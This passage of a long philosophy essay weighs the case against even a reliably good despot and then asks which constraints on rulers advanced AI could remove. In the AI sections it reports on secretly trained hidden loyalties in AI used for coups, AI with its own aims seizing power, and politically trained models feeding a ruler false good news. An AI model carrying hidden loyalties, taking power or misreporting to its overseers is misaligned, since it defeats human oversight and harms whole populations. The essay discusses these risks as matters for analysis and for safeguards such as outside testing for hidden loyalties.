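Even a wise, incorruptible and well-informed ruler dies, and the historian Edward Gibbon treated this as the central weakness of good despotism in chapter 3 of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776). He thought humanity had been happiest and most prosperous between AD 96 and 180, when five capable emperors, from Nerva to Marcus Aurelius, ruled Rome in turn. But this happiness depended on the character of whoever was emperor. Marcus left the throne to his 18-year-old son Commodus, who had many senators killed and fought as a gladiator. Conspirators had Commodus strangled in 192, and civil war followed.

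Gibbon's judgement of the good years is doubtful, since millions of people in the empire were slaves and he knew much more about senators than about peasants. His argument about the succession does not depend on it. A successor inherits a ruler's full powers but not the ruler's character. The more exceptional the ruler, the larger the expected decline in quality under the next one. If the correlation between the quality of one ruler and the next is 0.5, the successor to someone three standard deviations above average will typically be only 1.5 above.

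Long periods of good rule are also unlikely, even when each succession is fairly safe. If each new ruler has a one in ten chance of being disastrous, regardless of who came before, the chance of ten successions without a disaster is about 35 percent.

Plato used the Persian kings to explain why good rulers may have especially bad heirs. On his account, the first ruler's success creates the conditions that spoil the second. Cyrus spent his life on campaign and left his sons at court, where nobody was allowed to oppose them and everyone had to praise whatever they did. His son Cambyses murdered his brother and lost the throne. Darius, who had not grown up as a king's son, restored the empire but then raised Xerxes the same way Cyrus's sons had been raised.

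Rulers can choose their successors on merit, but this is difficult when they have sons. Each of the four emperors before Marcus Aurelius adopted an able adult as his heir, but none of them had a surviving son. Marcus had one, Commodus, and chose him. Aristotle thought that expecting a king to pass over his own children asked too much of human nature (*Politics* 3.15). If Marcus had passed over Commodus, any general who wanted the throne could have rebelled in Commodus's name, so the new emperor would have had a reason to kill Commodus.

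Hobbes called succession the greatest difficulty in monarchy, but he was mainly concerned with who has the right to choose the next ruler. He gave that right to the reigning monarch, since otherwise each monarch's death would bring back the war of all against all. Where a monarch left no instructions and no custom applied, Hobbes presumed that he would want his own child to succeed him. These rules do not ensure that the successor will rule well. If fighting broke out over who should govern for an infant king, Hobbes blamed the subjects' ambition rather than monarchy. This defence is weak because monarchy was supposed to be the form of government best able to keep ambitious people at peace.

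Some modern autocracies have handled succession better. From 1934 to 2000, every Mexican president left office after a single six-year term, and all but the last in effect chose their successor from the ruling party. The one-term rule lasted because the party would not let any president break it. China's leaders also began to retire on a regular schedule, but in 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay.

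Gibbon's factual premise is that nothing makes an absolute ruler's successor reliably good. A procedure that always produced good successors would disprove this only if the ruler could not override it to appoint a son or a loyal friend, and a ruler bound by it would no longer be absolute. The premise would also not apply to a ruler who never needed replacing.

### Powers that outlive a good ruler

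John Locke thought that good rulers could be dangerous because of what people let them do. In chapter 14 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he defines prerogative as the power to act for the public good without the law's permission and sometimes against the law. Rulers need some of this power because no law can foresee everything. To stop a fire from spreading, for example, somebody may have to pull down an innocent person's house.

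People rarely complain when a good prince oversteps the law for their benefit, so his powers grow. A later prince with different aims then treats those powers as a right and uses them to do harm. Locke therefore endorsed the saying that the reigns of good princes have always been most dangerous to their people's liberties (section 166).

Germany between the wars shows how a successor can misuse powers that an earlier ruler used for better ends. Article 48 of the 1919 constitution let the president govern by decree in an emergency. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it more than a hundred times, largely to protect a new democracy from uprisings and economic collapse. From 1930, his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, used it to support governments that had no majority in parliament, and in February 1933 he used it to suspend civil liberties at Hitler's request. Ebert's example made rule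 by decree seem normal, but the article was already in the constitution, so Hindenburg might have used it the same way without that precedent.

Locke's answer was that such powers never belonged to the prince, so the people may reclaim them by passing laws that limit the prerogative. He conceded that this had often led to conflict and sometimes to public disorder. Precedents can also restrain rulers, as Washington's retirement after two terms did until 1940. But such a precedent lasts only while rulers choose or are forced to respect it, whereas a ruler who inherits extra powers has an obvious reason to keep them.

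Locke's warning applies to rulers who still face some limits. A complete despot has no further powers to gain, so the danger comes only from the succession. Locke assumes that powers people allow to a ruler they trust tend to remain after that ruler has gone.

The early Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, for no more than six months, and for about three centuries the dictators left office on time. During that period, the Senate and rival noble families were strong enough to resist anyone who tried to stay. In 82 BC, Sulla captured Rome with his own army and became dictator with no time limit. He later resigned, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

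## Whether a reliably good despot would still be bad for subjects

The objections about rarity, corruption, ignorance and succession would not apply to a despot who was certain to remain wise, kind and well informed. Mill granted most of this for the sake of argument and still called good despotism "an altogether false ideal". Other philosophers have objected to it for reasons largely unrelated to how well subjects live.

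### Mill's argument about passivity

Mill argued that even perfect despotism would produce "a mentally passive people". A despot's subjects decide nothing about their common affairs, and few people will study a question if their conclusions can have no effect. The public therefore stays ignorant of public matters. People also come to care about what they act for, so those who do nothing for their country come to care only about themselves and their families. Mill believed that the main purpose of government is to improve the people themselves, and a despot who manages everything well while their abilities decay fails to do this.

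The premise about effort would also count against democracy. One voter among ten million almost never changes a result, so they have little more reason than a despot's subject to study tax policy. Mill saw part of this problem, admitting that in any community larger than a small town, most people can personally take part only in minor public business. He therefore relied on duties such as jury service and parish offices, which make people weigh interests other than their own.

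Mill conceded that work and family life would keep some practical intelligence alive under a despot, and that the country would still have scientists and trained officials. But he underestimated how active ordinary people can remain. The farmers of Xiaogang had lived under Mao for almost thirty years, yet they still arranged in secret to divide their fields. Mill could reply that hunger drove them to it, and that a despot who met all their needs would have made them more passive.

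An absolute ruler can also create the institutions that Mill thought educated people. In 1864 Alexander II of Russia introduced jury trials and elected local councils, called zemstvos, which built schools and hired doctors. He kept control of national laws and war. A wise despot who knew that passivity was harmful could do the same. Mill expected good despots to interfere more than bad ones, because a bad despot may leave people alone once he has his pleasures. His example of a well-meaning interferer was Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, whose regulations fixed how French manufacturers had to work. But a despot who interfered so much that people became helpless would not be wise. If Mill is right about what people need, they need real public responsibilities, but they don't need final control of the state.

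### Whether taking part improves people

The evidence that political participation makes people better informed or more public-spirited is mixed. Juries are a good test because luck largely decides which jurors get to deliberate. John Gastil and colleagues reported in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010) that Americans who had rarely voted before were more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury than those whose trials ended early. This improvement is modest and doesn't show that jurors became wiser or kinder.

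Other experiments found smaller effects. Peter Loewen and colleagues gave some students in Quebec a financial reason to vote in 2007, but this had little effect on what they learned about politics. In Sierra Leone, a programme gave randomly chosen villages grants and encouraged women and young people to help decide how to spend them. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel reported in 2012 that these villages gained better facilities, but that women and young people did not gain a lasting say in other local decisions.

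There is more support for Mill in historical evidence. In 2016 the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales reported that Italian cities that had governed themselves in the Middle Ages had more non-profit organisations than similar cities that had not. Schoolchildren in the once self-governing cities also seemed to cheat less in national tests. But these cities may already have been more cooperative, which would have helped them win independence.

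None of these studies tests Mill's claim directly. The experiments measured the effect of a little extra participation, and a lifetime without any participation might do more damage. The Italian cities without self-government did not have reliably good despots. Mill's premise that people lose abilities they never use is plausible, but his prediction that a well-governed nation would decline within a few generations goes far beyond this evidence.

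### Free opinion and education

A despot might try to keep people active by letting them speak freely. Mill argued that the despot would then have to choose between yielding to public opinion and suppressing it. Even a perfectly wise despot would face this choice, because people may reject a policy that is good for them or may want different things from one another.

Education makes the conflict more likely. Mill thought that any real education eventually makes people want to control their own actions, and he pointed out that Jesuits had taught the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century. Russia's zemstvos fit his prediction, since by 1904 many of their members were demanding a national elected assembly. Oman fits it less well, since Qaboos opened schools and kept his absolute power.

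A despot who always yielded would leave people as active as the citizens of a democracy. Mill objected that they would still hold their liberties "on sufferance", because the despot could take them back at any moment. He called them legally slaves, though of an indulgent master. This objection is separate from the one about passivity, and later philosophers made it central.

### Mill's exception and the defence of empire

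Mill did not apply his argument to peoples he considered unready for self-government. In *On Liberty* (1859), he accepted despotism over "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. He thought people who could not yet improve through free discussion could only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to find one.

Mill used this exception to defend British rule in India. He had worked from 1823 to 1858 for the East India Company, which governed much of the country until the British state took over. He argued that a good native despot was a rare accident, whereas a "more civilized" nation ought to be able to supply good despotic government constantly. He thought British voters and ministers knew too little about India to rule it directly, and preferred trained officials who had no other duty.

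Mill set these rulers a demanding standard. He called conquerors who did not even aim at their subjects' improvement "selfish usurpers", and he warned that European settlers needed strong restraint because they tended to treat local people as dirt. But his judgement of who was unready rested partly on prejudice. In the same book, he called "Orientals" the most envious people in the world, citing only folk tales and superstitions as evidence.

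Mill's exception also conflicts with his main argument. If people develop political abilities by using them, despotism should keep them unready for self-government. Mill also argued that even a well-meaning Parliament never saw any question as a working man would, because workers had no share in it. Foreign officials would find it harder still to see India as Indians did. Those officials would also decide when Indians were ready to govern themselves, and they would lose power if they decided that Indians were ready.

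British rule did poorly by Mill's own test of improvement. Half a century after he wrote, the 1911 census found that only about 6 percent of Indians could read and write. Independent India gave every adult the vote in its first general election, in 1951–52, when fewer than one in five were literate, and has had elected governments for most of the time since. If British rule prepared Indians for this, much of the preparation came from the limited elections Britain had allowed, which were practice in self-government.

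### Diderot on the danger of kindness

The French philosopher Denis Diderot thought a good despot was especially dangerous because kindness makes people stop resisting. He knew Catherine the Great of Russia well. She called herself an enlightened ruler and supported him financially, and he visited her in St Petersburg. According to Mortier's *Rousseau et Diderot, deux tempéraments, deux politiques*, Diderot asked in notes that she saw only after his death whether she meant to keep her despotic power and pass it on or to give it up.

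Diderot also contributed anonymously to the *Histoire philosophique des deux Indes*, a history of European colonies published under the abbé Raynal's name. A passage in the 1780 edition, usually credited to Diderot, calls one just, firm and enlightened despot a great evil, a second in succession a greater one, and a third the most terrible scourge a nation could suffer. According to the passage, people can escape a slavery imposed by violence, but three gentle reigns send them to sleep. Mortier quotes a similar remark by Diderot that three Elizabeths in a row would have made the English the lowest slaves in Europe. Mill likewise thought that Augustus's mild rule had left the Romans too spiritless to rebel against Tiberius.

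If subjects lose the habit of resisting under a good despot, even a small risk of a later tyrant could outweigh the benefits of the despot's rule. Suppose the despot makes them better off by 5 units a year for 30 years, a gain of 150, and there is then a one in ten chance of a tyrant who makes them worse off by 100 units a year. If they are still used to resisting and would remove the tyrant in 2 years, the expected loss is 20 units. If they have lost the habit and would take 20 years, the expected loss is 200 units, which is more than they gained.

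Rome only partly supports the claim that mild despotism has this effect. Conspirators killed Caligula, Tiberius's successor, less than four years into his reign, so Romans could still remove a tyrant. But while senators discussed restoring the Republic, the palace guard made Claudius emperor. The *Histoire philosophique des deux Indes* describes the same pattern in the Ottoman Empire, where soldiers killed sultans but did nothing to prevent the next tyranny. Long despotism may therefore weaken people's ability to govern themselves more than their willingness to overthrow a particular ruler.

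Denmark is a better counterexample. Its kings had absolute power from 1660 to 1848, and generally used it mildly by the standards of the time. Yet in March 1848 a crowd in Copenhagen demanded a constitution, and the king agreed without resistance. Nine successive absolute monarchs had not made the Danes politically passive, although elected advisory assemblies had given some of them political practice since the 1830s.

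Diderot's warning that people under a good despot forget how to resist matters only if a bad ruler might eventually take power. But the *Histoire* also makes an objection that holds even if every future ruler is good. A shepherd may force a flock from a poor pasture to a richer one, but a ruler may only try to persuade people who prefer to stay where they are. A prince who did good against the general will would be a criminal simply because he had exceeded his rights.

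### Kant on paternal government

Kant, in *On the common saying* (1793), objected to a ruler who treats subjects as a kind father treats young children. He called this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because subjects would have to rely on the ruler's judgement of how they ought to be happy. People disagree about what happiness is, so a law designed to make everyone happy imposes one person's idea of it on the rest. If a despot banned wine and everyone lived longer, Kant would still object that those who preferred a shorter life with wine had a right to choose it.

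A good despot could avoid this objection by protecting people's rights and otherwise leaving them alone. Kant's test of a just law is whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, and an absolute ruler can pass laws that meet this test without asking anyone. Kant also held that one person's will cannot make law for a commonwealth. But he denied the vote to women, servants and labourers, so most adults in his ideal state would have lived under laws made by others.

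Kant was less hostile to absolute rulers than his phrase suggests. He said that subjects must obey even a law that would probably make them less happy. The political theorist Taylor argues that Kant consistently supported enlightened absolutism as a stage toward democratic self-government, with the monarch starting the change. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* notes that Kant also used the word for any government in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out. In that sense, even a ruler who left people alone would be a despot, but this is a weaker objection than his objection to paternal rule.

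### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. Suppose two women do the same work, earn the same money and make the same choices, but one is a slave whose master lets her do as she likes. Pettit says the slave is dominated because her choices depend on her master's permission. A good despot's subjects depend on the despot's permission in the same way.

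Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so if the master is certain never to interfere, the slave can do everything that the free woman can. Pettit answers that on this view a slave could become free by flattering her master until he left her alone, which seems absurd. His answer is persuasive for ordinary masters, but a reliably good despot would not interfere even if nobody flattered him.

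Domination can also lower welfare in ways that depend on what subjects know. People who fear a ruler's displeasure watch what they say and avoid risks. They would have no reason to do so if they knew for certain that the despot would stay good. But many would still be afraid of a despot who was certain to stay good if they could not know this.

Some people may also dislike having others decide for them, however good the decisions are. In an experiment published in 2014, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found that participants gave up money to keep control of a decision. This suggests that people value control beyond the results it brings. But the participants controlled a whole decision, and might have paid much less for one vote among millions.

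In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that Pettit has misdescribed what is wrong with despotism. He holds that people have a complaint against being placed below another person, whether or not that person might interfere with them. A law that everyone has an equal say in can restrict people as much as a despot's law, but it puts nobody beneath anyone else. Employees have bosses, but they can resign, the boss's authority covers only their work, and outside work the two are equals. A despot's subjects have none of these protections.

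Kolodny's account explains better than Pettit's why a guarantee of kindness would not remove the problem. A despot who is certain to be kind is still above everyone else. The account does not settle how much this inequality matters compared with being healthy, rich or safe.

### Whether only results matter

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks rule by a despot is not bad in itself. In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), he argues that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power unless it leads to better results for everyone affected, including better protection of their basic rights. By this standard, democracy is justified where it works best, as he thinks it usually does in the modern world, but people should prefer a despot who would reliably do better. He also thinks it is not an insult to deny people power they would use badly.

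Kolodny could answer that people can object to having a superior without wanting power over anyone themselves. He could also agree with Arneson that a good despot would be preferable in an extreme case, such as one where the despot would save 10,000 children a year whom a democracy would let die. Kolodny would add that the subjects still had something to complain about, and Arneson would deny it.

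The disagreement over a reliably good despot depends on whether people can be wronged without being worse off. Suppose someone secretly reads a friend's diary, tells nobody and never acts on it, and the friend never finds out. Most people would say the reader wronged the friend. Someone who cares only about results could reply that people condemn snooping because it usually does harm, and that they have the same intuition even in the rare case where it doesn't. The diary case supports the idea that people can be wronged without being harmed, but it does not show that such a wrong outweighs large gains in welfare.

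### Which objections concern welfare

| Objection | What subjects lose | Whether it applies if the despot is certain to stay good |
|---|---|---|
| Mill on passivity | Knowledge, initiative and concern for others | Yes, unless they have other public responsibilities |
| Diderot on resistance | Protection against a later tyrant | No |
| Kant on paternal government | The right to seek happiness in their own way | Only if the despot imposes one idea of happiness |
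| Pettit on domination | Independence of another person's will | Yes |
| Kolodny on inferiority | Equal standing | Yes |

Mill and Diderot make claims about welfare that evidence could support or refute. Kant's paternal ruler might lower welfare by misjudging what people want, but Kant would object even if the ruler made everyone happier. Whether Pettit's objection concerns welfare depends on what liberty means. If liberty is part of welfare and requires independence from anyone else's will, every despot lowers welfare by definition, but if it requires only that nobody interferes, the kind master's slave has lost none of it. Kolodny's objection would hold even if every subject were content, though subjects who minded having a superior would be less satisfied with their lives.

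## Which constraints technology could remove

Even Stalin and Mao needed farmers to feed the cities, soldiers to obey orders and officials to tell them what was happening. Their rule also ended when they died. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do nearly any work people do, including physical work through robots, might free a ruler from several of these needs at once. No ruler has such AI yet, so arguments about it rely on what weaker systems can do and on past rulers who needed their subjects less than most.

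### Subjects' labour and taxes

Olson's stationary bandit looks after his subjects because he lives on what they produce. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the same dependence explains much of what modern states provide. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers. If AI produced most of a country's output, it would also generate most of the tax revenue, and governments would have less reason to provide either.

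Suppose a ruler takes half of output. Subjects produce 90 coins a year, and schools costing 4 coins a year would raise that by a tenth. The ruler would get back 4.5 coins, so the ruler builds the schools. If machines take over most jobs and subjects produce only 20 coins, the same schools would bring the ruler 1 coin, less than they cost, however rich the machines have made the country.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) named this problem after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do less for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies. They expect AI's version to be stronger, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

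However, oil states differ too much for the curse to be a law. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make governments more autocratic, though other researchers dispute this.

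Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich autocrats spend generously on their subjects when they fear revolt, as Qaboos had good reason to do. Drago and Laine argue that AI would remove this fear by detecting plots early and supplying drones to crush them. If so, subjects would lose most where AI replaced both workers and soldiers.

AI may also bring a government less income than oil does. Rival developers keep releasing cheaper models, which could hold down profits, although the government could still tax the firms that use these models.

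### Soldiers, police and clerks who can refuse

In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. But refusal works only if enough people join in. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the Beijing protesters in 1989, the party replaced him and the army still cleared the streets.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let one person or a small group seize power without this cooperation, even in a democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys no one else. Someone who helps build AI, such as a company executive, could secretly train it to be loyal to them, and it would keep that hidden loyalty if an army later adopted it. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or design weapons.

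In each case, fewer people have to agree. Suppose a coup fails if any essential participant refuses, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing. With 20 participants, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 12 percent. With three, it is about 73 percent.

AI could also end quieter refusals, like those of Frederick the Great's officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if the ruler really controlled them, would not take bribes, build their own power bases or have objections of conscience.

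So far, AI has replaced few of these people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people a year after buying facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, but people operated the machines remotely. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's government is pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. A judge can still show mercy, but may find it safer to follow the recommendation.

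Replacing people with AI also makes a ruler dependent on the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out, and would have few people left to control it. AI with aims of its own could then take power for itself. Even if the AI is obedient, the ruler might depend on the loyalty of the engineers who can change its instructions, as earlier rulers depended on their palace guards.

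Developers could instead build AI that refuses unlawful orders. This might restrain a ruler better than human conscience does, because copies of the same system behave alike. The party could replace General Xu with a more obedient officer, but if a ruler's whole army ran on such a system, every copy would refuse. Uniformity also makes obedient AI more dangerous than a human army, since no unit would hesitate. Whether this constraint survives therefore depends largely on who decides how the AI behaves and whether anyone else can check. Davidson and his co-authors want outside experts to test AI for hidden loyalties and several institutions to have access to the most capable systems.

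### What rulers don't know about their subjects

The ignorance that fear creates in an autocracy can kill people, as it did in China in 1959, but it also protects dissidents.

The best measurements of how AI affects protest come from Beraja and colleagues, who combined Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of local unrest from news reports. When unrest in a prefecture (a district smaller than a province) was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. This shows that the police believed in the technology, but not that it worked. Comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy most where they expect trouble.

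The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police own. They tested whether weather that usually leads to protests had less effect where police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other government offices also made no difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run places having both more AI and less unrest.

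The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and in the simplest version it could be due to chance (p between 0.05 and 0.10). News reports may also miss protests that censors hide. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

More recent reports show governments using AI much more widely but don't measure its effect on dissent. According to Ryan and colleagues, AI now does much of China's online censorship, deleting banned material within seconds. They studied more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement, though they expect this need to shrink. The state is also developing AI to monitor what people write and say in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which commercial models handle poorly.

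Elected governments use similar tools, as Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* found. Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, describe the Indian government using AI surveillance against student protests. Indian police have used facial recognition to arrest people on their way to protests, according to a Tech Policy Press report cited in the newsletter *The global net* (2026). But India's courts can still intervene. Kava and Karunakaran report in *Explained* that India has no specific law on facial recognition, but that a case before the Delhi High Court challenges police surveillance at a protest site.

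Recognising a person's face in a crowd is much easier than knowing what that person thinks. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool for autocrats. The political scientist Eddie Yang describes one such weakness, which he calls the digital dictator's dilemma. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so the data used to train an autocrat's AI contain less of the information needed to predict dissent.

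Political control of AI could also bring back the problem of officials who flatter the ruler. Chinese rules require developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, and forbid output that harms the national image. A model trained to follow such rules might give a ruler false good news, as officials did when they exaggerated harvests to Mao. A ruler who wanted the truth could keep an uncensored model and use it to check the fields by satellite. AI is therefore more likely to correct a ruler's ignorance of facts than ignorance of people's opinions, and only if the ruler wants to know.

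### Death and succession

Terror eased after Stalin and Mao died because their successors wanted different things or had different fears. The economist Bryan Caplan calls succession the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts in his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" (extracts published by Econlib, 2005). Such a regime needs successors who believe in it. But to keep up with freer countries, it has to let its future leaders see how people live there, and this weakens their belief.

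Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that successors are often milder also because dictators eliminate anyone nearly as ruthless as themselves. North Korea has so far avoided this softening without AI by passing power from father to son twice.

Caplan worried about any technology that would solve the problem of succession, such as medicine that might greatly extend a ruler's life. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that a regime could use reliable lie detectors to exclude anyone who does not sincerely believe in it.

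AI that can match people at almost any task might also make a human successor unnecessary. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in" (2022). People forget, change their minds and die, but a computer can store a detailed record of someone's goals and correct copying errors indefinitely. AI could apply those goals to new situations and check its decisions against the original record to prevent drift. Copies of the same AI could run the police, the army and the economy. If no outside power could defeat such a regime, they think it could last for millions of years or longer, though they don't claim that this is likely.

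Holden Karnofsky also takes this possibility seriously, but he called it a weak point in his case for the importance of this century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 paper is more thorough, but nobody has tested whether AI could apply a person's goals faithfully for even a few decades in a changing world.

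A ruler would also have to decide who could change the AI's instructions. If the ruler could change them, a rival who stole the ruler's access could too, so coups would still be possible. If nobody could change them, the ruler could not correct mistakes in them, and might be reluctant to give up control while alive.

### Rival states and emigration

Rival states limit rulers by threatening to defeat them and by offering their subjects somewhere to go. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep the rest in.

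A state with a large lead in AI might overpower all its rivals, and threats such as engineered pandemics might persuade states to unite under a world government. Caplan feared that a world government could become totalitarian, because its future leaders would have no freer country to compare it with.

No state currently has such a lead. China and the United States both have advanced AI, and Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) notes that a Chinese system has outperformed the best American ones on certain benchmarks. A world dictatorship is unlikely while several powers keep pace with one another. But competition between them might no longer help their subjects. South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers and soldiers because they had dangerous neighbours, whereas a ruler with robots to build and fly drones would need neither. Kulveit and colleagues argue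 that military competition pushes states to replace people with AI, since states that rely on human soldiers and officials risk falling behind.

Emigration might also restrain rulers less. A ruler who doesn't need workers loses little when they leave, and other countries would have less economic reason to admit them. Leaving may not bring safety either. Ryan and colleagues report that China is seeking to use its minority-language monitoring in other countries. But a ruler who has no use for discontented subjects also has less reason to stop them from leaving.

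### Whether all the constraints would disappear

A regime has to overcome nearly every threat to last for centuries. Suppose that each year it has a 2 percent chance of falling to a coup, a 2 percent chance of collapsing over the succession and a 2 percent chance of losing a war. It would last about 17 years on average. Removing two of these dangers would extend that to only 50 years. To last 1,000 years on average, it would have to reduce the total risk to about 0.1 percent a year.

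Caplan put the chance of permanent totalitarianism within the next 1,000 years at 5 percent. 80,000 Hours thinks the chance is much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be permanent. Neither estimate comes from data, and Caplan made his in 2008, before AI could do much of what it does now.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats an AI-driven collapse of democracy as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a good reason not to treat those accounts as forecasts, but AI could weaken several constraints on rulers before it could do every job.

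AI can help citizens too. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, notes that encrypted messages and the internet help people to rebel. AI could help a small opposition group translate leaflets, investigate corruption or plan a campaign. But this help is less useful if the government controls the computers that run the AI, and advice from an AI can't stop an armed drone. Citizens are best placed to secure lasting protections while their rulers still need them, as Norwegians did before their country found oil.

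| Constraint | Present strength | Effect of advanced AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for subjects' labour and taxes | Strong in most countries, weaker in oil and mineral states | Removes most of the selfish reason to invest in people | High, if machines can do nearly all work |
| Soldiers, police and clerks who may refuse | Strong when many refuse together | Removes it if the AI obeys the ruler, but could strengthen it if the AI refuses unlawful orders | Medium |
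| Ignorance of what subjects do | Already weakening, especially in China | Weakens it further | High |
| Ignorance of what subjects think | Strong where people fear punishment | Weakens it, but self-censorship and politically trained AI preserve some of it | Low to medium |
| Death and succession | Strong, with exceptions such as North Korea | Could remove it through longer lives or AI that preserves a ruler's goals | Low |
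| Rival states | Strong, with several powers close together in AI | Removes it only if one state gains a decisive lead, but rivalry may do less for subjects | Low to medium |
| Emigration | Moderate, and weak where borders are closed | Makes the loss of workers less costly to rulers | Medium |

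## What a ruler's values would decide without constraints

In the invented famine, any of five causes could have kept the grain from reaching the north. Near-total technological power would remove most of them. Satellites would show the ruler which fields had failed, machines would carry the grain through the snow, and obedient robot palace guards would not demand a share. If the north still starved, it would almost certainly be because the ruler wanted the grain for something else or refused to believe the machines' reports. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of extreme ideologies, argues more generally that as people gain control over nature, outcomes depend less on accidents and more on what the powerful want.

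### Extending the evidence to unconstrained rulers

Studies of past rulers are consistent with this. Jones and Olken found the clearest leader effects among autocrats without parties or legislatures, and the ability of Europe's monarchs mattered only where institutions left them free to act. If leader effects grow as constraints weaken, they should be largest when no constraints remain. They might appear even in the poorest countries, where Jones and Olken found none, because AI could do the work of officials that rulers there may have lacked.

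This extrapolation is uncertain, because the contrast between autocrats and democrats reversed when researchers used revised growth figures. Every ruler in these studies also depended on human soldiers and officials, so the data cannot show whether leader effects would keep growing or level off if nobody could refuse an order.

Growth may also be the wrong outcome to extrapolate. If machines did nearly all the work, the economy might grow fast under any ruler who left them running, and even a selfish ruler would want more output. Rulers could then have less effect on growth but a very large effect on who received the output.

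The measured effects also combine values with ability, and AI could make a ruler's own ability much less important. In the earlier example of clumsy and able rulers, intentions mattered three times as much among the able ones. If AI made every ruler able, intentions would always matter that much, and ability would explain none of the variation between rulers. Values would therefore account for a larger share of whatever leader effect remained.

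### Whether slight benevolence is enough

Great wealth is the main reason for hope. If output is 1,000 times what subjects need to live comfortably, a ruler who gives them only 1 percent of it leaves each of them with ten times what they need.

Very little kindness would produce such a gift. Suppose the ruler divides output to maximise

ln(own consumption) + 0.01 × ln(subjects' consumption)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles. This ruler cares a hundred times more about doubling his own consumption than about doubling his subjects', and gives them about 1 percent of output however large the economy is. If output were only twice what subjects needed, they would get 2 percent of what they needed and starve. Past rulers with so little kindness had a selfish reason to keep farmers alive. In a rich enough economy, slight benevolence could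 also keep subjects alive, but a ruler with none might give them nothing.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a more ambitious version of this argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People benefit less and less from extra spending on themselves, but their wish to help others may fade much more slowly. A rich enough person might therefore spend almost everything on others, even if they were only weakly altruistic.

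MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this would happen, because some selfish wishes may never be satisfied. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want ever more copies of themselves. Today's billionaires also give away fairly little. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

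The 6 percent figure is evidence against the ambitious version but fits the modest one, since 6 percent of output would give subjects 60 times what they need. However, the figure is an average, and a single ruler might resemble the billionaires who give almost nothing. Billionaires can also gain praise and tax relief by giving, which an unconstrained ruler would not need.

In his 2025 Forethought article *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson gives another reason for hope. People often mistreat others to gain something, and a ruler with secure power and enormous wealth has less to gain. Mugabe's farm seizures, which followed his defeat in a referendum, fit this idea. But security also removes selfish reasons for treating people well, such as the fear of revolt that helped persuade Qaboos to build schools. A secure ruler's treatment of people then depends on how the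 ruler wants to treat them for its own sake.

### What a small share of output cannot buy

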